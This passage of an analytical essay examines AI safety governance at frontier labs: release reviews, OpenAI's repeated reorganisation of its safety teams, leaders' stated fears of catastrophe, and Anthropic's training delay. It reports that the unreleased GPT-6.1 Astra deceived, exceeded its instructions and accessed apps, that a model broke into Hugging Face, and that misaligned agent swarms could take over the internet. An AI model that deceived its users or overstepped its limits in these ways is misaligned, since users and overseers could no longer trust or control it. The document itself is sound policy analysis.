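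OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners" and had tested extensively, both internally and externally. An unnamed member of the team that runs OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests told the Post that the team had completed them all on a compressed schedule. According to The Decoder, the same person called this "just not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

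The team had also prepared for a short test. A few weeks before the launch, it began dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback plan was a good idea because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without committing to the newest model, so a bad test result would have been much easier to act on. But it did not give the testers more time to find one. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the decline somewhat, because testers of a later model can reuse methods from an earlier one.

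In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's testers now had only a few days to test some models and fewer resources for reducing risks. OpenAI was then preparing to release o3, as Storyboard18 notes. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had helped it work faster. Automation shortens the time needed to run known tests, but it helps less with designing new ones or with trials that depend on people. For example, outside specialists created the harder virology test that revealed o3's progress.

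Early access for outside testers doesn't fully solve this problem either. A tester who receives the model a few days before launch works under the company's deadline and knows the model less well than the company's staff.

By 2026 OpenAI was staging some releases, including that of Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities. The US government had earlier asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Staging works better for frontier models than it did for Bard because a developer can withhold a dangerous ability while selling the rest, whereas Bard's main fault, inaccuracy, affected all its users.

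Even a good release review comes too late for some frontier risks. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, had not been released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly describes checks at three stages: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and guarding against misuse after release. Internal use involves no public launch, but researchers can also be impatient to work with the best model available.

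### Which reviews delayed a launch

Companies have sometimes delayed or canceled a release for safety reasons. The cost of waiting seems to explain a good deal of the difference.

| Product | What waiting would cost the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google, 2020) | Little, since no rival had a hugely popular chatbot | Withheld |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft, 2023) | A chance to be first among the search companies | Launched, then restricted |
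| Bard (Google, 2023) | More ground lost to ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users | Launched as an experiment |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Less than usual, because a tested earlier version was ready | Launched on schedule |
| GPT-4o voice feature (OpenAI, 2024) | One feature of a model already on sale | Delayed to the fall |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | An upgrade to a model released weeks earlier | Canceled |

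The delay of GPT-4o's voice feature is the more ordinary case. OpenAI launched the rest of the model and kept testing the voice feature for safety. The company could be patient because only that feature had to wait.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case because OpenAI gave up a whole model. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive than OpenAI would accept, and it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Neither behavior is among the capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework, so the company seems to have relied on its own judgment of the test results.

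OpenAI had unusually good reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it already had plenty to sell. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially if its main attraction is working without human help. And OpenAI had already moved resources toward safety after the Hugging Face incident (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and another public failure would have hurt its business.

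The decision could still be sincere, but this suggests that a company will more readily stop a release when the danger also makes the product worse. Bard's inaccuracy made the product worse too, but Google had nothing comparable on the market and launched anyway. The hardest case would be a company that is falling behind and has a model that works very well for paying customers but is dangerous in the hands of a few others. A model that poses a biological-weapons risk could easily fit this description.

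Authority probably matters as well. The warning about Bard went to product, research and business leaders whose chief executive wanted a launch. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the head of safety systems publicly explained the decision, which suggests that the safety staff had real influence, though not necessarily the final say. The severity of the findings surely differed too. OpenAI did not use its fallback for GPT-4o, presumably because the tests found nothing alarming, and a review that lets a safe product launch on time has worked. There are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly.

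Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The earlier cases support that argument, since Google's reviewers could not stop Bard and the joint safety board could not make Microsoft wait. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra about as freely as it cancelled it.

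## Internal champions, advisory teams and reorganizations

Reviewers who can't stop a launch have to persuade the people who can, which depends on knowing them. Technology companies reorganize often, so the practices that responsible-AI staff built on these relationships have tended to be fragile. OpenAI has repeatedly rearranged or broken up its safety teams since 2024, so it is a good place to look for the same weakness in frontier safety governance.

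### Persuasion without power

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to these workers, but executives gave them little support, which left them with little money for things like better data and no authority to require changes before a launch.

The first was that launches took priority. Executives set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often consulted the responsible-AI staff only after training a model, when little could change before the deadline.

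The results of ethics work were also hard to measure. Companies rewarded employees for raising metrics such as revenue or monthly users, while a successful ethics intervention often produces nothing that can be counted. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and the intern never saw evidence strong enough to show this.

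Finally, constant reorganization undid much of what persuasion had achieved. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

Without a required review, a concern comes up only if an employee takes the risk of raising it, and that employee's promotion may depend on the launch. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to find a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees from marginalized backgrounds often felt more pressure, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported.

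Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019), whose study Ali and colleagues build on, identified three beliefs that work against ethics staff in technology companies: that technology can fix social problems, that the most able people rise to the top, and that the market is the best guide to what a company should do. These beliefs may help explain why people who like their ethics colleagues still overrule them.

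Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the 25 they interviewed may not be typical. They also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they knew of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the interviewees were not exaggerating their isolation.

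*Minimum Viable Ethics* is based on 26 interviews in 2023 at eight companies, some of which had more formal processes by then. Responsible-AI staff had a good deal of control over measuring problems but much less over fixing them. At a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a high-priority launch was told that the team had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Yet the scientist thought product managers should make the final decision, and several others also saw their job as supplying information, so evidently not all responsible-AI staff want the authority to stop a launch.

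Staff could persuade product teams by pointing to a legal requirement, showing that a change would improve the product, or using a public crisis, during which managers briefly gave staff much more control. One participant thought a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of executive disagreement. Concerns that fit none of these arguments rarely got attention.

### How a practice lapses

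These interviews suggest how a governance practice can disappear while the written policy stays in place. A team without formal power works through relationships. Over months, its members learn which engineer has influence, which manager will make time for a test, and what the company tried before. Almost none of this is in the policy. When a reorganization moves the team, or the person with the best contacts leaves, the successor has to start again with new colleagues who have their own deadlines, and some of them stop sending their products for review. The policy is still on the website, so outsiders don't notice that practice has decoupled from it.

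Practices that do not need a champion should last longer. Several teams in *Minimum Viable Ethics* started with an optional review, "banging on virtual doors" to get products submitted, and then made it compulsory with support from leadership. Others built fairness measurements into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product, so the results appear no matter who works there. But one participant pointed out that a built-in measurement doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

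If this is right, safety work tied to a required step, such as testing a model before release, should survive a reorganization fairly well. Research and advice that depend on a team's standing should be more at risk.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led the team. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Few responsible-AI teams had had a leader of that rank or a commitment of resources that specific.

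Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and in The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) he described disagreements that had reached a breaking point. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

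The pledge was hard to enforce, though it looked precise. It could have meant a fifth of the chips for all four years, or a fifth of their total output at some point in that period. It also excluded computing power that OpenAI acquired later, so the pledged amount was bound to shrink as a share of the company's total. OpenAI published no schedule or running account. The team depended on executives for each allocation and had little leverage except the risk of public embarrassment for the company. It had been disbanded by the time the public learned of the shortfall.

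Other experienced people left soon afterward. John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, were "being increasingly marginalized". Kokotajlo is a committed critic and had no access to what went on behind the scenes, but the departures are publicly documented.

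OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason, and OpenAI moved the team into other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The team therefore probably didn't end because of a sharp disagreement about the facts.

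OpenAI had created its Mission Alignment team a month earlier to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team had a different job from Superalignment, which did technical research, although Gizmodo suggests that it was Superalignment's successor. Achiam resigned in July 2026.

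As far as is publicly known, none of these three teams ran a required step in OpenAI's release process. The Preparedness team did, and it lasted longer. OpenAI created it in 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change when it happened.

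The testing continued under other people. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that by April 2025 several teams shared the preparedness work and the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all of its governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, and its leadership would rotate every year. Rotation sensibly protects against depending on one champion, but a new chair every year may struggle to build much authority.

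The changes still seem to have done some harm. One anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Another anonymous former employee said that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and who was working on it. Turnover on a safety committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 is evidence that does not depend on these accounts. The committee included Sam Altman, other directors and five senior employees. Within a year, only two of those five employees were still in the same or similar roles.

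In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving after two years in the role. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organization under a research leader.

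Weeks later, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that the two accounts agree on the arrangement and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

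The disagreement is mostly about whether several subject leads who report to the same boss count as a team. OpenAI had described a similar division of the work in 2025, so the structure was not entirely new.

Executives outside safety were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer all left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. One source called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Much of the turnover in safety may therefore be ordinary turnover at OpenAI. That is reassuring about motives, but a team that works through relationships loses them whatever the reason for a departure. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, and Agarwal had left in July.

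### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees, including safety staff, founded Anthropic, so some of its champions also run the company. This protects safety work from a hostile reorganization, but it also ties that work to what a few founders believe. Anthropic has also attached some duties to a post. Its Responsible Scaling Policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, and by October 2024 the role had passed from one cofounder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. The duties outlasted the first officer, but both men were insiders with a large stake in the company, so the handover is poor evidence of how a lower-ranking officer would fare.

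Google DeepMind placed its main AGI safety researchers inside a wider safety and alignment organization. The researchers said in 2024 that their team was growing and had an executive sponsor, the cofounder Shane Legg. This continuity should preserve expertise and working relationships, but it does not give researchers a say in decisions made elsewhere in Google. Turner, for example, campaigned internally against the Pentagon contract without success and has since left.

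Schulman took his experience from OpenAI to Anthropic, then joined a startup, Thinking Machines Lab, about six months later. When a researcher moves like this, the field may lose little, but the company they leave loses someone who knows how its models and people work. That loss matters because frontier safety governance depends on each company governing itself.

### Whether embedding gives safety staff more influence

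OpenAI defends the merger by arguing that safety staff have more influence when they work inside the groups that build the models. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that much faster model training and shorter release cycles had created bigger coordination problems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Calcalist reports that OpenAI also described the changes to Preparedness as deeper integration and denied any retreat.

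The interview studies support much of this. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff did best when they joined a project at the design stage, and that teams usually called them in too late. *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that staff with more information about upcoming products could choose their priorities better. Ethics teams separate from the product teams had to learn about products through personal contacts, and were not told some launch dates. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can suggest a change before the expensive part of training begins, which no outside reviewer can do.

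But having access to a product team is different from having authority over it. The scientist who heard that the findings would not matter also belonged to a team that had tried embedding its members with product groups. The projects differed in how they worked, what resources they had and how they viewed what the product team was doing. When the two sides disagreed about blocking sensitive inputs to a generative product, the product team kept the disputed feature but accepted the stricter limits elsewhere.

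Embedding also changes who hears about a disagreement. If the heads of safety and research are equals and cannot agree, one of them will probably take it to the chief executive. Under the merged structure, Glaese can settle it herself. This is faster, and she can order a change to training directly, but the people above her may never learn of the objection. An employee whose manager is responsible for research progress also has some reason to keep objections mild.

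A separate team does not guarantee that objections reach decision-makers. At Google, Gennai led the group that reviewed Bard, and she edited her reviewers' document to remove their recommendation to block it. It matters more that reviewers can present their own conclusion to the person who decides.

The first months after the merger are modestly encouraging for OpenAI, which extended its monitoring of Astra and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. But these choices also followed the Hugging Face incident, and responsible-AI staff had found that a crisis temporarily gave them unusual power. A better test of the merged structure would be an objection raised during a quiet period to a model that OpenAI badly wants to release.

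On this evidence, embedding safety staff in research groups probably helps most with decisions about how to build a model and least with decisions about whether to release it. A company could embed most of its safety staff and keep a small independent group that must approve each release. The two designs conflict mainly when a company presents embedding as a substitute for the independent group.

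### Telling absorption from dissolution

When a company breaks up a safety team, it usually says the work is continuing elsewhere, and sometimes that is true. Four things would show whether the company absorbed the team's work or let it lapse.

| Evidence | Absorption | Dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | The new owners can block a release, or their recommendation goes unedited to someone who can | The new owners advise the manager responsible for the launch |
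| Headcount | About as many people spend most of their time on the old duties | Staff keep their jobs but do other work |
| Computing power | The work has its own allocation, and the company reports how much it used | Safety staff compete with product teams for each request |
| Whole risk picture | One group weighs all the dangers of a model together | Each specialist sees only one danger |

The Preparedness team seems never to have had stop authority, so a reorganization could weaken its staff's influence but could not remove any formal power. An outsider therefore learns least about Preparedness from looking at stop authority.

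Moving seven people from Mission Alignment to other teams leaves the number of employees unchanged but may reduce the hours spent on their former work to zero. A reorganization is therefore better judged by how many people spend most of their time on a duty before and after the change than by total headcount. OpenAI has not published those numbers for Preparedness.

Computing power is harder to fake because a company has to take it from other uses. The 20% pledge would have been a good measure if OpenAI had reported how much of the promised computing power was used. OpenAI has already estimated how much computing power its monitoring uses, and a similar figure for safety research would make another broken pledge easy to spot.

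Someone has to assess a model's risks together because dangers combine. Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and also harder to monitor than its predecessor. A cyber specialist might accept the first finding by assuming that monitoring works, and a monitoring specialist might accept the second by assuming that the model can do little damage. Constantin originally argued that no single team at OpenAI now assesses the risks together. OpenAI later replied that the specialists report to Jain, and the Safety Advisory Group should also see all of the results. But a shared boss may not have the time or staff to study how the findings interact, and if the combined judgment rests mainly with Jain, OpenAI again depends on one person staying.

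OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that it absorbed at least part of the disbanded team's work. It raised the possibility of a Critical rating about a week after the reported disbandment and confirmed the rating within a month, so evaluations were still running and someone was acting on the results. But the evaluations may have relied on tests that the old team designed. Those tests will become too easy as models improve, and the effect of the reorganization should be clearer once OpenAI has to replace them.

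## What leaders believe about catastrophic risk

OpenAI's merged safety organization depends on what its executives will support, as responsible-AI teams did before it. There is some reason to expect safety staff to do better, because an AI catastrophe would harm the executives too, whereas a biased hiring tool harms job applicants whom the executives selling it will probably never meet. Several AI executives say publicly that the danger of catastrophe is real. If they mean it, they have a selfish as well as a moral reason to give safety work the senior support that, according to Smith and colleagues, helps bring practice back into line with promises.

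### What the leaders have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, also lists Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as a signatory. Musk's signature is better documented on the Future of Life Institute's open letter from that spring, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Krishan does not list Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

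Amodei has since become much more specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, Amodei (2026) called powerful AI a test of "who we are as a species", but warned against "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about the risks. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He asked the industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed the same day, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed.

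Zuckerberg has said less. In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he acknowledged "novel safety concerns" but wrote mostly about what the technology would do for individuals. Some of Meta's senior researchers seem more worried. Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, is among the 1,386 frontier company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.

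Talking about safety is easy, so how often a company does it shows what the company chooses to emphasize, not what anyone there believes. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website up to July 2025. "Safe" and its variants peaked at 687 mentions in 2024, and "risk" peaked at 386 the same year. Only 16 of the articles used any form of the word "ethics". Also in 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

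### Why belief helps safety work and also speeds up the race

Leaders who fear a catastrophe tend to fund and staff safety teams and listen to them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. By contrast, the responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting money for better data.

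But the same fear can be a reason to build faster. In January Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable". If he is right, a company that declines to build it only leaves others to do so, and he argues that this could put AI in the hands of authoritarian states.

A reader called RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a company's leaders think things will go well with a probability of 80% if they build advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. The company's choice then depends on its chance of leading the race, which can be called q:

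Chance of a good outcome if the company races = (q × 80%) + ((1 − q) × 60%)

With an even chance of leading, this comes to 70%, which beats the 60% the company would expect if it dropped out. If the leaders believed the danger was greater and lowered both probabilities by 30 points, racing would still be better by the same margin. The choice depends on how much more they trust themselves than their rivals, and most founders probably trust themselves a good deal more.

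The argument is weakest in assuming that the rivals' odds would stay at 60%. If one company's withdrawal eased the race enough to raise those odds above 70%, dropping out would be the better choice. Nobody knows these numbers, but Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

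Amodei's own defense, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies more on influencing other companies than on arriving first. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since safety frameworks spread after Anthropic introduced its own, but competitors can also lead a company to weaken its commitments. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors.

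In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would take part only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of them offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

### Stated belief compared with practice

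For the same index, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The existential safety grade covers a company's plan for keeping advanced AI under control, its internal monitoring, and its own and outside safety research.

| Company | What its leaders say about catastrophic risk | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
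| Anthropic | Serious, and a reason to slow down | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Serious, and backed Amodei's call | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Serious, and backed Amodei's call | C | D |
| Meta | Acknowledged, with little emphasis | D+ | F |
| xAI | Serious, and backed Amodei's call | F | F |
| Mistral | Played down, at times dismissed | F | F |

Of the nine companies, the three whose heads signed the extinction statement rank highest, and Mistral, whose leaders worry least, ranks last. This is some evidence that belief matters, but the top three also differ from the others in money and experience. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that he would not guess whether they did well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest.

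The grades are also low in absolute terms, especially for existential safety, where a leader's fear of extinction should show most clearly. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so its panel may be demanding, but a D+ is still lower than one would expect from people who think their product could end civilization.

xAI is the hardest case for the idea that worried leaders run safer companies. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors, and announced xAI less than four months after the open letter asking for a pause. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. They also found no test data on automated AI research, and no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Its score fell from 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 in 2026, out of a possible 4.3. Meta's rose from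 1.06 to 1.32 over the same period, although its leader has shown much less alarm.

The comparison between the two years is rough because the indicators changed. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, so part of its low score may reflect secrecy, though a company with a substantial safety team could easily have said so. Meta's improvement came partly from a more detailed safety framework, which it published as American and European legal deadlines approached. Ignoring that pressure would give Meta too much credit. Together, the two companies suggest that a legal deadline can do more to improve a company's safety documents than a chief executive's worry about the risks.

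### Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026

Anthropic, which has the best grades and the most outspoken leader, recently took the clearest step yet to act on beliefs about catastrophic risk. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to give staff time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. ABC News reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

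Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

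Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

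Both descriptions can be right, because a six-week delay can erase a good part of a company's commercial lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to make Anthropic's weights much harder to steal before the new model exists. If Anthropic does that, the delay was worthwhile regardless of its effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

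The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it as progress accelerated. Lifland estimates that it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. They say the effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

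Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own measures are very small by that standard, and he seems to know it, since he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, according to Gould and Bostock's estimate. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

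Lifland shares Amodei's fear that AI might be catastrophic, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if that failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and expects that the right choices can make the risks "very small". An outsider who knows that a chief executive is worried therefore still knows fairly little about when that person would stop developing AI.

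It is also hard to confirm that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. METR's embedded team could check this. The 14-day wait also needs checking, because Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

### Whether belief can replace stop authority

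Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Unlike the pause commitment Anthropic dropped in February, this promise depends only on the judgment of the company's leaders. Anthropic's policy did not require it to delay training in November and will not require it to next time.

The other leading companies also leave the decision with their executives. The index's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executive approval.

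A chief executive who believes in the danger is in effect a very powerful internal champion, but that person may leave or come to think differently. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He changed his mind in 2026, after AI began to speed up its own development and after the Hugging Face incident. New evidence made him more cautious, but a few years without incidents or a very capable Chinese model could make the next leader less cautious.

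Formal authority is not enough by itself either. OpenAI's board used its power to fire Altman in November 2023, and he was back within the week. A stop authority needs people who will defend it when someone powerful objects. Belief in catastrophic risk among leaders and staff can provide some of that support, so it works better alongside a formal rule than in place of one.

Stock-market listings bring in shareholders who may not share leaders' beliefs about catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on November 19, and its new shareholders bought a stake in a growing business. The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose directors, which gives the company some protection from these shareholders, though so far the company has not needed much. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and they closed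 15.9% higher on the day, at $106.45.

One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Investors may also have thought, like the forecasters, that the delay was small. They would probably react differently if a rival released a much stronger model while Anthropic was still holding back its own.

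## Safety research that also improves products

Shareholders who would dislike a long delay may be happy to pay for other safety work, because customers want the results. Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers intend. A model that follows instructions and doesn't cheat on its tasks is both safer and easier to sell. If most alignment research is like this, it is protected in a way that ethics teams rarely were, because a company that cut it would lose business.

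### How a safety technique became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of safety research that also improves products. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. In RLHF, people compare several answers to the same request and choose the best. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers originally developed RLHF for safety.

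In 2022 OpenAI applied the technique to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also used RLHF in ChatGPT later that year. Few responsible-AI teams could ever show their executives that their work had improved a product this much.

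### Sorting safety work by who gains

RLHF is unusual in how much it helps the company that pays for it. Other safety work benefits customers less, or not at all.

| Type of work | Examples | Who gains | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that sells | Following instructions, reliable agents, fewer shortcuts on tasks | Customers, at once | Little beyond the research itself |
| Misuse filters | Classifiers that block help with weapons | The public, and the company if the filter permits an earlier release | Extra computing and frustrated customers |
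| Work that can only delay or forbid a release | Dangerous-capability evaluations, tests for hidden goals | Mostly the public | Time, and sometimes the whole product |

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its models more useful. Learning from human feedback was the subject of 39% of the papers. Only three papers dealt mainly with models' tendency to seek power, and curbing that tendency could make a model less useful. An AI that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and both traits worry researchers.

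Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, fits the commercial explanation less well, because it accounted for 24% of the papers but helps products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than its incentives. The count leaves out unpublished research, and companies have a reason to keep commercially useful results from competitors.

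Companies do gain from dangerous-capability evaluations, since good results reassure the public, and regulators increasingly ask for such tests. But this gives companies a reason to want tests their models will pass, and Delaney and colleagues warn that they may make their evaluations too easy. Paying outsiders to write the tests only partly solves this, because outsiders, like company-paid auditors, have an incentive to please the company that pays them.

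### What a misuse filter costs

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how much research can reduce the cost of a filter. Anthropic writes a set of rules, the "constitution", about what a model may and may not help with. A language model generates examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The company pays for such a filter in two ways:

Cost of a filter = extra computing + revenue lost when the filter refuses legitimate requests

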